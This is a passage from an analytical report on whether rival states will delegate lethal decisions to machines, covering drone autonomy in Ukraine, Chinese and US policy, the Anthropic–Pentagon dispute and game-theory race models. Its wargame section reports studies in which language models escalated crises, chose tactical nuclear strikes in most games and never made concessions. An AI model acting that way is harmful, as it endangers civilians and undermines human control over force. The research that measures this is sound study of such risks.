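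But remote control doesn't solve the shortage if each machine still needs an operator. An army with 100 pilots and 500 drones can fly only 100 at once if each pilot must steer one all the way. If software does most of the flying, each pilot might manage five, but can give each drone only a fifth as much attention. Ukraine hopes autonomy will reduce the number of decisions each operator has to make, according to UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*. CSIS found that soldiers can also learn to use the autonomous modes in half an hour to a day, much less time than it takes to learn to fly by hand.

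### How far Ukraine has gone

Ukraine's stated position is that a human must make any decision to strike, Hunder reported in November 2025. CSIS found the same in March 2025, and judged that no weapons on the battlefield could yet find, select and attack targets independently. Guided drones of any kind were rare in 2024, making up 10,000 of the nearly two million drones Ukraine bought that year, or about 0.5 per cent. In August 2026, Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, still said every system in use had a human in the loop to a considerable degree, according to UNIAN.

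Fedorov has given a different account. After losing his post, he told the New York Times that Ukraine had recently tested a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. Tom's Hardware also reports that Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024. If so, Ukraine did this before Russia's first reported use of the V2U, in February 2025. A former minister has little obvious reason to invent something that contradicts his government's policy, though he might want to advertise Ukraine's technology. It is unclear how much the software decided in "autonomous mode", and some of those drones may only have finished attacks on soldiers a pilot had picked out.

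The clearest Ukrainian case of delegation is defensive. The Octopus, a drone that destroys other drones in the air, is designed to attack without anyone approving each interception, according to The Cipher Brief. A ship's captain who uses a Phalanx delegates in the same way. Intercepting drones in the air carries less risk to bystanders than an attack on the ground, although debris can still hurt people. Britain agreed in 2025 to manufacture Octopus for Ukraine.

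Not everyone in Ukraine expects delegation to spread to long-range attacks. One expert interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* (September 2026) doubted that operators would disappear in the short or even medium term. A drone that flies 200 kilometres by itself may go wrong on the way and threaten its own side or civilians. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, thinks that hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones could plausibly be fighting within a few years, but says this hasn't happened yet.

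### China's policy and its army

No public evidence from a war shows how much China would let its machines decide. The fullest statement of its policy is China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), which it submitted to UN talks in Geneva. China proposed to ban weapons that have all five of these features:

- they carry enough explosive or other means to kill;
- no human intervenes or has control at any point in the task;
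- nobody can stop them once they have started;
- they kill regardless of conditions, places and targets;
- they learn by themselves and develop beyond what people expected.

Very few weapons would meet all five conditions. The Zaporizhzhia drone was lethal and nobody could stop it, but people had chosen where it went, it looked only for certain objects, and nothing suggests that it learned as it flew. China's proposed ban would therefore not cover it. Gerald Mako, who wrote the Lieber Institute article, thinks the narrow definition protects systems that China itself is developing.

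But China also set strict conditions for the weapons it would accept. They must always be under human control, and people must be able to suspend them at any time. People cannot suspend a drone that has no radio, or an ordinary guided drone once jamming has cut its link. Taken literally, the paper neither bans these drones nor makes them acceptable. China could decide to do either, and it also wants each country to decide on its own measures for acceptable weapons.

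China says armies want autonomy mainly to depend less on people and outside resources, adapt to changing conditions and survive on the battlefield. Its explanation doesn't mention speed. These reasons fit Ukraine's experience with jamming and shortages better than they fit the idea of a race to make decisions faster.

Chinese military writers discuss speed more openly. They expect war to become "intelligentised", with AI as central to fighting as computer networks are now. China's 2019 defence white paper said that intelligent warfare was on the horizon. In 2016, Chen Hanghui of an army college in Nanjing suggested that combat might eventually reach a "singularity", after which human brains couldn't keep up and people would have to leave most decisions to machines. This is close to the argument that rivals will outpace teams, but it is one officer's view of what might happen and doesn't show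 that China's leaders have approved such a change.

The Chinese army's structure gives some reason to doubt that China's leaders would approve delegating decisions to software. The army serves the Communist Party, and its commanders share authority with political officers and party committees. Its own press has also complained for years about the "five incapables", meaning commanders who can't judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy troops or deal with the unexpected. Leaders who hesitate to let a colonel act alone may be even less willing to trust software, which nobody can question or punish afterwards.

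The same distrust could also push them to delegate to machines. A program will not defect or refuse an order, and headquarters can set its limits in advance. A leader who doubts his junior officers could replace them with programs and keep the important choices for himself. China might then delegate most tactical decisions but almost no political ones. Its army could respond very quickly within the limits set in Beijing, but quite slowly to anything outside them.

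### The United States and the Anthropic dispute

American policy doesn't require a person in the loop. Under a 2023 Pentagon directive, commanders and operators must be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. The directive allows supervised weapons to select and attack targets when time is short, especially to defend bases, vehicles or ships against mass attacks. Human judgment could mean approving each shot or deciding when to switch on the weapon.

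The tone changed in early 2026. A few days after releasing an "AI First" strategy, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth urged his department to question every requirement and "accelerate like hell", according to the Lowy Institute. This strongly suggests that he wanted to adopt AI quickly. It is only weak evidence that he wanted weapons to fire without approval, because a department can install a planning tool quickly and still require an officer to sign every order.

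A dispute with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, tested this more directly. On 26 February 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to remove safeguards on surveillance in the United States and on fully autonomous weapons from the company's contracts with the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic's CEO drew two red lines. The Pentagon said no*. In his statement, which the Effective Altruism Forum reposted as *Anthropic statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*, he argued that such weapons couldn't match the judgement of trained troops and needed guardrails "which don’t exist today". He had offered to work with the department to make the weapons more reliable, so his objection was at least partly to the present technology, and he might drop it if the technology improves.

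The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that it had no interest in using AI to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to ARY News' *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*. But he insisted that Anthropic allow its model to be used for all lawful purposes, and gave it until the next day to agree. On 4 March, Anthropic received a letter designating it a supply chain risk, which it believed had never happened to an American company before. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, announced that Anthropic would go to court.

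The two sides' public positions on weapons were closer than the quarrel suggests. The department may have objected only to a supplier deciding what an army can do. But Parnell's assurance rules out little. American law has no general ban on autonomous weapons, so a promise to stay lawful doesn't exclude them. A promise of "human involvement" doesn't exclude them either, since the Russians who sent a drone to a petrol station were involved. The dispute therefore shows that the department wanted to keep its options open, not that it had decided to delegate.

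It also had little bearing on weapons like the Molniya. Ukrainian developers train small models for cheap onboard chips, often starting from free, open-source software, so a company that withholds a large language model doesn't stop anyone from building such models.

### Whether the premise holds

| | Shown in use | Stated in policy | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Drones that choose an aim point near a place people selected, on Ukrainian evidence | Opposes new binding rules | That this has gone beyond trials |
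| Ukraine | Drones that finish an attack after losing their pilot; according to a former minister, fully autonomous strikes | A person decides every strike | That a shortage of soldiers will lead to more delegation |
| China | No public evidence from war | Would ban only weapons with five features at once; others must stay under human control | That its army will delegate for speed, or hold back to keep political control |
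| United States | Guns such as the Phalanx, which can fire without approval | Allows supervised weapons; denies wanting any "without human involvement" | That it wants to keep the option of going further |

The premise that at least one serious rival will delegate is therefore true in a narrow form, since Russia has probably let some drones choose what to hit within a small area. But Ukraine seems to have done something similar, possibly earlier, so the evidence doesn't show that adversaries are readier to delegate than Britain's friends.

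It also doesn't show that Russia gained any tempo. The Molniya had an advantage because nobody could jam it, and Ukraine can respond to that without delegating attacks. Tom's Hardware reports that Zaporizhzhia has put up roughly 240 miles of anti-drone netting, and that people there have propped plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse the software. Interceptors are different because a large group of attacking drones leaves the interceptors' operators very little time, whether or not those drones have pilots.

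### Pointing at the other side

Governments usually cite their rivals' better machines, and less often their rivals' willingness to let machines act alone. According to VTC News, Fedorov described AI drones as the centre of a new technological race in which Ukraine must deploy them quickly and widely or fall behind. *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, published by the state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, likewise presents Ukraine's battlefield AI as a way to counter Russia. Neither argument depends on Russia having removed humans from its military teams, because Russia's larger number of soldiers and many jammers are reason enough.

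Chinese diplomats come closer to the full argument. In interviews for *China's position on autonomous weapons*, Chinese delegates to the Geneva talks defended their narrow definition by saying that weapons with no human oversight could soon exist, especially in technologically advanced countries such as the United States. In 2021, China's disarmament ambassador, Li Song, called on great powers in particular to show restraint, according to the South China Morning Post. British officials had a similar worry about their own adversaries in 2017, when they warned against legal limits that adversaries might not share, and each side could find some support for its worry in the other's documents.

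Public examples of Russia or the United States giving this reason are harder to find. Parnell's demand to Anthropic was about lawful use and didn't mention a rival. Hegseth's talk of winning implies an opponent, but he could want speed without believing that China has removed people from its decisions. Officials may make the argument in classified papers, where outsiders can't check the evidence.

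Companies also have a reason to encourage the belief that nobody can hold back. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* ("It is already impossible to stop development", 2026) is an interview with Maksym Savanevskyi, communications director of The Fourth Law, which sells drone navigation modules for $50 to $100. He may well be right, and his company knows the technology, but it would lose business if governments decided to stop.

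### The bomber and missile gaps

The United States has badly misjudged a rival's forces before. At an air show near Moscow in July 1955, the Soviet air force flew a small number of new heavy bombers past the crowd more than once, which made the fleet look much larger. American intelligence then forecast that the Soviets would have several hundred by the end of the decade. Congress voted extra money for American bombers, but photographs taken by U-2 spy planes from 1956 onward suggested that the Soviet fleet was much smaller than forecast.

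The missile gap followed the same pattern. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, American intelligence estimated that it might have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged such estimates by boasting about how many missiles his factories could make. In September 1961, using satellite photographs, American intelligence cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The United States was already ahead, but it still went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

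Analysts made both errors by treating what Soviet factories could produce as what the Soviet Union would have. Concluding that a drone chose its own target because its wreck contained a Jetson Orin would be a similar mistake. Self-interest also contributed to the errors, since the US Air Force gave some of the highest estimates and stood to receive the new bombers and missiles.

Photographs eventually corrected those estimates, because a bomber or launch pad is hard to hide. Delegation is much harder to observe. Satellite photographs can show the guns on a Chinese destroyer but not whether the crew has set them to automatic, and China could change the setting on every ship in an afternoon. Wreckage can reveal the setting only after the shooting has started, and only if the enemy leaves the memory readable. A mistaken belief about a rival's delegation could therefore last longer than the belief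 in a missile gap did.

Governments can also err by trusting a rival too much. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its senior scientists defected in 1989. China's promise to keep its weapons under human control may be sincere, but a British planner has no way to check.

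## When does one side's delegation force the other's?

A British planner who can't tell whether a Chinese destroyer's guns are on automatic must still decide how to set the guns on British ships. If the last premise of the objection is right, a planner whose rival delegates has little choice but to delegate too. Whether that premise is right depends on how the disadvantages of delegating compare with those of being outpaced.

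### Two choices and four results

The model below is an illustration with invented numbers. Two rival states each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to team (keep people in the decision) or delegate. If both team, each scores 0. If only one delegates, it gains *v* from being faster but loses *a* from accidents caused by its own machines, and the slower state loses *L*. If both delegate, neither gains *v* because neither is faster. Each still loses *a*, and also loses *b* from the harm their machines do by reacting to each other.

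| One side's score | Rival teams | Rival delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Team | 0 | −L |
| Delegate | v − a | −(a + b) |

Against a rival that teams, delegating pays if v is greater than a. Against a rival that delegates, it pays if a + b is less than L. Either condition can hold without the other, which gives four possible results. With v = 4 and L = 10:

| a | b | Delegating alone (teaming scores 0) | Delegating after the rival has (teaming scores −10) | Result |
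|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 | −5 | Both delegate |
| 5 | 3 | −1 | −8 | Both team, or both delegate |
| 2 | 9 | 2 | −11 | One delegates and the other teams |
| 5 | 6 | −1 | −11 | Both team |

With a = 2 and b = 3, each side does better by delegating, no matter what its rival does. Both therefore score −5, although both would have scored 0 by teaming. This is the prisoner's dilemma. *Game Theory for Human–Machine Teaming*, an article for the Australian Army, uses the term "price of anarchy" for what players lose by failing to coordinate, which here is 5 each. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes arms races similarly, with everyone improving their weapons, nobody gaining much of an advantage and all of them in more danger. The objection about faster rivals assumes that military delegation works like this.

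If the accident penalty rises to 5 while b stays at 3, neither side wants to delegate first, because delegating alone scores −1. But if one side has already delegated, the other should follow, because it then scores −8 instead of −10. Both sides teaming is therefore an equilibrium, and so is both sides delegating. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only together, but each settles for a hare if they expect the others to leave.

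With a = 2 and b = 9, the side that delegates first gains 2. Its rival then does better to stay slow and lose 10 than to follow and lose 11. This is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Each side wants to be the only one that delegates, so each has a reason to delegate quickly and to make sure the other knows it has. In another equilibrium, each side delegates with a probability of two thirds. The worst outcome for both, in which both delegate, then happens four times in nine.

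With a = 5 and b = 6, teaming is best whatever the rival does. If the rival delegates anyway, a side that keeps teaming loses 10, but it would lose 11 by delegating too.

A high accident cost therefore deters a side from removing its people first, and a high interaction cost deters it from following its rival. Teaming is fully secure only when both costs are high. In the game of chicken, teaming doesn't last because each side gains by removing its people first, even though a side does best to keep its people once its rival has removed its own.

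Rivals may also value accidents differently. Suppose one government counts the accident cost as 2, the other counts it as 5, and b is 3. The less careful government delegates whatever its rival does, and the more careful one then follows because −8 is better than −10. If b is 6, the less careful government still delegates, but the more careful one keeps its people and loses 10. So one government that cares little about accidents can push another into delegating, but only if fighting between their machines doesn't add too much damage.

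The result also changes if the slower side can protect itself. If hiding and deception cut L from 10 to 4 in the prisoner's dilemma, a side loses 5 if it follows its rival in delegating but only 4 if it doesn't. Each side would still gain by delegating first, though, unless the same defences also reduced v below 2.

### How much suspicion it takes

In the stag hunt, a side's choice depends on what it expects. Let p be the probability it gives to its rival delegating. Teaming then scores −10p on average. Delegating scores −1 if the rival teams and −8 if it doesn't, which averages −(1 − p) − 8p, or −1 − 7p. Delegating is better when:

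−1 − 7p > −10p, which means p > 1/3

In general, the threshold is (a − v) ÷ (L − b − v). A side that saw a 20 per cent chance of its rival delegating would keep its people in the decision. If a false report raised this estimate to 40 per cent, the side would remove them, although its rival had changed nothing. If the rival learned of the false report and expected this reaction, it would have a reason to delegate first.

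False reports like this could be hard to correct, but officials don't need certainty to keep people in the decision. With these numbers, they would still be right not to delegate if they thought there was a 30 per cent chance that the other side already had.

The model allows only one choice, but a navy can change its settings every day. Repetition can sustain restraint even in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each side threatens to delegate permanently if the other ever does. A side that cheats gains 2 once and then loses 5 in every later round, so the threat works if the chance of another round is always at least two sevenths, or about 29 per cent. That assumes each side notices the cheating and survives it, but a navy may not discover its rival's new setting until it has lost too many ships to respond.

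### What published race models add

Researchers have built more detailed models, mostly of races to develop a technology. In the best-known, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a working AI gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

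If nobody knows anyone's capability, a team that cuts its safety slightly is a little more likely to win, but any victory becomes more dangerous. With n teams, the gain and the danger balance when s = μ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1. Two bitter enemies with μ = 1 each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the race has a 50 per cent chance of ending in disaster. The formulas in the paper give these risks for some other races:

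| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Every version of the race is safer when there is less enmity and when μ is higher, meaning that skill matters more relative to cutting corners. Information raises the risk because teams cut more corners when they know they are weak or that a rival is close behind.

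This need not conflict with the stag hunt, where reliable news that a rival is holding back would calm both sides, because the information is different. Armstrong and colleagues give their teams information about how capable the others are, while the British planner wants to know what a rival permits its machines to do. Britain might become less careful if it learned that China has an excellent autonomous weapon, but should become more careful if it learned that China keeps the weapon switched off.

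The highest score always wins in that race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, make the result partly a matter of luck. Two states with scores k₁ and k₂ compete, and the first wins with probability:

e^(mk₁) ÷ (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and m measures how decisive the race is. If one state is ahead by 0.1, it wins 52 per cent of the time when m is 1, 65 per cent when m is 6 and more than 99 per cent when m is 50. The more decisive the race, the more a state gains by cutting corners, so the risk generally rises with m. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than secrecy only when m is above about 6.

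If that carries over to delegation, the pressure to delegate should be greatest in short exchanges, where a one-second lead can decide the outcome, and weaker in campaigns that depend on supplies, allies and luck. A government could then face a prisoner's dilemma in missile defence but have no reason to delegate the planning of a war.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with two historical cases. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik publicly when the United States was close behind, and the Americans hurried to launch their own satellite four months later. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. Both cases fit the model, but they can't test it, because the researchers chose them as illustrations and they differ in many other ways.

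One extension of the model is closer to the position of two armed forces that both use autonomous weapons. In the basic version, only the winner uses the technology, so only the winner can cause a disaster. In the extension, the loser's carelessness counts too. Each state then bears the full burden of its own caution but shares the benefit, so both become less careful. If neither state knows its capability, enmity is 0.9 and both states' choices count equally, safety falls by 45 per cent from any level below the maximum.

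Other models get different answers largely because they include different harms. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. A country that pauses for safety therefore becomes less secure, which creates a prisoner's dilemma. But this measure leaves out accidents caused by a country's own machines. In *To regulate or not* (2019), careless players move faster but risk a disaster that affects only themselves, so the model includes accidents but not harm from the two sides' interaction.

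In two models, a rival's willingness to take risks doesn't automatically force everyone else to take them. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) includes a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe for countries that race and a penalty for the country that loses, and argues that self-interest could lead countries to stop racing. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that a moderately hostile country that is behind doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

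Most of these models also describe a race for a technology that one side wins once, which does not fit delegation easily. A navy can delegate control of its close-in guns while keeping people in every other decision, reverse that choice in an afternoon, and approve some actions in advance.

### Accidents alone and together

Few armed forces have let their machines fight each other unsupervised, so much of the evidence on b comes from finance. The UK Ministry of Defence traced the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 to a small trader's algorithm, but American regulators, in a joint report that September, placed more emphasis on a large investment company. At 2.32 in the afternoon, the company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, on an index of American shares. It set the program to sell at a rate of 9 per cent of recent trading volume, whatever the price.

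High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and quickly sold them to each other. This increased the volume, so the program sold faster. In 14 seconds, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they had started with. Each program was doing roughly what its owner wanted, and the damage came from how they reacted to each other. (The small trader, Navinder Sarao, pleaded guilty in 2016 to manipulating the market, but economists disagree about how much he contributed to the crash.)

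At 2.45, an automatic rule at the Chicago exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. The price stopped falling and soon began to recover. Five seconds was too short for the firms' managers to work out what had happened, but it gave their programs and other buyers a chance to return. People had helped by writing the rule in advance, a kind of pre-authorisation.

Regulators then added more halts. From June 2010, trading in many large companies' shares paused for five minutes if the price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes. From 2013, new rules also halted the whole American stock market for 15 minutes if it fell by 7 per cent, which happened four times in March 2020. But the nearly 1,300 halts on 24 August 2015 made it harder to price funds that held many of the affected shares.

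On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty software and lost more than $440 million in about 45 minutes, without any such spiral. In the model, Knight's loss belongs in *a*, and most of the Flash Crash's damage belongs in *b*.

Trading firms didn't go back to placing orders by hand after either accident. Evidently the advantage of speed still outweighed the expected cost of accidents, or the firms feared what would happen if only their competitors stayed fast. That supports the objection. But the damage was much easier to repair than damage in war. The exchanges ran the market, so they could stop every program at once, and they cancelled more than 20,000 trades afterwards. No one can undo the sinking of a ship, and rival navies have no shared authority that could stop both sides' systems.

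Making these interactions safer can also encourage delegation. With a = 5 and b = 6, teaming is best whatever the rival does. If some military equivalent of a trading halt cut b to 3, the game would become a stag hunt, in which a side delegates if its rival does. The halt would make the world safer if both sides had already delegated, but it would also give each side less reason to hold back from delegating.

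### Games with human players

Wargames come closer to the military setting. In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, report one in which people played states with AI and autonomous weapons. The speed of these systems led to escalation the players had not intended. This is what b represents, although one exploratory game can't show how often it would happen or how much harm it would do.

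The players also set their machines to different levels of autonomy to signal resolve, so a state might delegate to frighten its rival even if it gained no speed. A government that publicly gives up its chance to intervene is like a driver in the game of chicken who visibly throws away the steering wheel to force the other to swerve. But if both governments do this, neither can stop. RAND also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that the other side wanted to de-escalate.

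A state that delegates alone may also gain less from machines than it hopes. RAND suggested that crewed systems might deter an opponent better than uncrewed ones. If so, a state that replaces its crews with machines gains speed but loses some deterrence, so v is smaller than a comparison of reaction times would suggest.

Human players don't necessarily respond to a rival's AI. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games from early 2023, run as a randomised trial, in which the level of AI capability had no observable effect on strategy. Players mostly kept combining diplomacy, economic pressure and other tools. This is some evidence against the idea that people automatically copy a more automated rival, but the players were managing a crisis, and a captain who had just lost a ship to a faster opponent might react differently.

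### Language models in wargames

Since 2024, researchers have also let language models make the decisions in simulated crises, as Rivera and colleagues did in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes the design, in which eight copies of a model each ran a country through a 14-day simulated crisis, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to starting a conflict. The games began with an invasion, a cyber attack or no incident. All five models escalated at first, and no pattern predicted when they would.

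*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, and that violent or nuclear actions were rare. A version of GPT-4 that had not been trained with human feedback escalated most. A government would be unlikely to choose that version, so the average across all the models probably overstates the danger from a finished product.

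More recent models play a more sophisticated game but are not reliably more cautious. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other as leaders of nuclear-armed states in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both models announced an intention and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, which did not have to match the announcement. A random rule occasionally replaced a choice with a more aggressive one, and only the affected model was told it was an accident.

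Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Payne counts three cases and attributes two of them to the accident rule, which pushed already extreme choices to the maximum. This is a small example of how a and b can combine, since a malfunction does more damage when both sides are already close to the limit. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing.

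Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour most. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Its win rate rose from zero to 75 per cent, so escalation worked. A deadline here meant a fixed number of turns, not a limit on thinking time, but the result suggests that a machine that seems restrained in calm tests could act very differently when it is about to lose. Payne cautions that other features of the scenarios with deadlines may explain part of the change.

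*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with many separate questions instead of long games. The models had to recommend actions in 151 scenarios written by specialists. The study varied the country and the wording and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, though these were overwhelmingly threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, 1.9 per cent of the time, but it was also the model most likely to recommend no escalation at all.

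The inconsistency may matter more than the averages. All five answers matched on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. If a commander tests a model once, likes its answer and gives it authority to act, the same model may give a different answer in a crisis. A rival would also have difficulty predicting it, which could increase b as well as a.

Only one earlier study offers much of a comparison between models and people. Jensen and colleagues report that Lamparth and colleagues found models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a US-China wargame without nuclear options. People also start wars, so without such a comparison, a high rate of escalation among models doesn't show that adding a person would lower it.

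*GT-HarmBench* (2026) tests language models on something close to the two-player model. In one question, a defence minister must choose between a verifiable limit on autonomous weapons and an arms race, and the outcomes form a prisoner's dilemma. Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate and Claude Opus 4.5 chose the limit. One answer from each model is little evidence of how either behaves in general, but a government that used AI advice to decide whether to delegate could get a different recommendation from a different supplier.

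The wargames are relevant to a possible future in which language models direct forces or advise the people who do. They don't measure the software that guides a Phalanx or a Molniya drone, which can't negotiate, bluff or choose a nuclear strike. Even as evidence about language models, 21 games are very few. An article in War on the Rocks calls for calibrated AI players and for games that researchers can control and repeat often enough to tell a real effect from chance.

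### The case that delegation is unavoidable

In *Beyond Belief* (2024), Andrew Hill and Steve Gerras, who teach at the US Army War College, make the case for delegation more bluntly than most officials would. They are frightened by what they call empowered military AI, which makes lethal decisions independently, but they argue that moral objections have rarely stopped people from developing terrible weapons. They also think critics confuse the claim that armies shouldn't delegate with the claim that machines couldn't do the job.

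Hill and Gerras give three reasons for expecting machines to take over. First, people tire, forget and become emotional. Second, they see no reason why human intelligence should be the upper limit. Third, a person in the loop will become a bottleneck in a fast war and resort to risky shortcuts, which could make the machine perform worse as well as more slowly. They quote Frank Kendall, then the US Air Force secretary: "If the human is in the loop, you will lose."

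Their third reason is that Russia and China have strong motives to delegate. Both have shrinking working-age populations, and autocrats may prefer machines to soldiers who could turn against them. Both also fear falling behind the United States. Hill and Gerras write that "simple game theory" suggests these governments will feel compelled to develop such weapons even if they share Western doubts.

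The argument becomes stronger if defeat is catastrophic. In the version of the model where teaming was best whatever the rival did, a was 5, b was 6 and L was 10. If L rises to 100, neither side gains by going first, but following a rival means a loss of 11, compared with 100 for staying behind. The threshold for p falls to 1 ÷ 90. A government would then delegate if it saw just over a 1 per cent chance that its rival would, and intelligence agencies can rarely rule out a chance that small. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise suggests that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

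But whatever makes defeat catastrophic may also raise b. If L is 100 because a war could destroy the country, two sets of unsupervised machines could also start that war. If b is 96, following brings a loss of 101, and the government should keep its people in the decision. James Johnson, a specialist in AI and nuclear strategy, argued in 2020 that replacing human empathy and critical thinking in strategic decisions would be fundamentally destabilising. His argument was theoretical and included no measurements, but Hill and Gerras don't offer any either. Their game-theoretic argument holds only if they are right about the sizes of a, b and L.

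Hill and Gerras recommend that the United States lead in developing these weapons. In a prisoner's dilemma, this wouldn't change what Russia and China do, because they would delegate anyway. In a stag hunt, it could be the reason they delegate, especially since Hill and Gerras list fear of the United States among Russia's and China's motives. Hill and Gerras argue that a country needs weapons of its own to have any influence over arms control. They expect that arms control won't stop the technology, but hope it could prevent the worst kind of race. A government may need something to bargain with, but it could develop and test a weapon without permitting it to fire unsupervised. Rivals would still worry about how quickly the government could reverse that policy.

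Kendall's remark also supports less than it seems to, because in the same statement he allowed for people to supervise the AI and objected to their trying to intervene. Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, accepts that unaided people can't keep up but proposes moving their authority instead of removing it. People would stay in the loop for decisions that could escalate a war and on the loop when tempo matters most. They could also be "near the loop", shaping the machine's aims and thresholds throughout. Annett doesn't test the proposal, and people's habit of approving whatever the machine suggests could undermine it.

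Some doubt the technology as well. In experiments that the US Army War College ran with staff officers from the army's command for North America, language models lacked reliable calculation, real geospatial reasoning and dependable long-term memory, according to an article in Military Strategy Magazine. The article claims only that delegating staff work to them may be unsuitable in the near term. Other kinds of software already calculate and navigate well. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, sees much hype in claims that military AI will transform deterrence. Hype can still influence a government that believes it, since each side's choice in a stag hunt depends on what it expects the other to do.

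Hill and Gerras accept that they could be wrong and want tests to settle the matter. They would require an AI to beat the best human experts in complex simulated battles, and would give up only after repeated failures, which they think could take decades and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Such tests are a fair way to find out whether a machine fights better than a person, but they are much less useful for estimating a, because serious accidents may be rare. If a weapon gets through 1,000 realistic trials without a wrongful engagement, the usual statistical rule of thumb still allows a true rate as high as about 0.3 per cent. At that rate, 10,000 engagements would include around 30 wrongful attacks.

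The harm that could come from opposing machines interacting is even harder to test for. An army can make its own machines fight each other, but they will probably share designs, data and assumptions that a rival's machines don't have. A realistic trial would need the rival's software with its wartime settings, which the rival is unlikely to provide.

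## How to tell a working team from one in name only

An army can delegate decisions to machines without anyone choosing to. The UK Ministry of Defence warned of "the illusion of a human made decision", but did not explain how this would happen. A likely route is a series of changes, each of which a sensible officer could defend. First, software proposes more targets than its reviewers can examine properly, so they spend less time on each. The software then shows only its best option to help them keep up. Since the reviewers now hardly ever object, their commander lets the software's choice go ahead unless someone stops it.

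### How review becomes nominal

The number of proposals can grow very quickly while staffs shrink. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) gives the example of a human staff that finds 100 lawful targets a year and an AI system that finds 50 a day, which would be 18,250 a year. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) report that an American army corps using the Maven software needed only 20 people to match a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000.

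Suppose four reviewers receive 120 proposals an hour. Between them they have 240 minutes, or two minutes for each proposal. If the software improves and the staff stays the same, the time runs out quickly:

| Proposals an hour | Time for each, with four reviewers | Reviewers needed to keep two minutes for each |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 2 minutes | 4 |
| 300 | 48 seconds | 10 |
| 600 | 24 seconds | 20 |
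| 1,200 | 12 seconds | 40 |

The time left for thinking falls even faster. If a reviewer needs eight seconds to open a file and read the heading, cutting the time per proposal from two minutes to 12 seconds cuts the time to think from 112 seconds to four. The number of missed errors also grows faster than the number of proposals. Suppose the software is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, and reviewers catch half of its errors when they have two minutes but only a tenth when they have 12 seconds. Raising the number of proposals from 120 to 1,200 an hour then raises the number of missed errors from three to 54 an hour.

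The reviewers could instead spend two minutes on each of the 120 most doubtful proposals and approve the other 1,080 unread. That might be a better use of their time, but if the software picks the doubtful ones, nobody will examine the cases in which it is confidently wrong.

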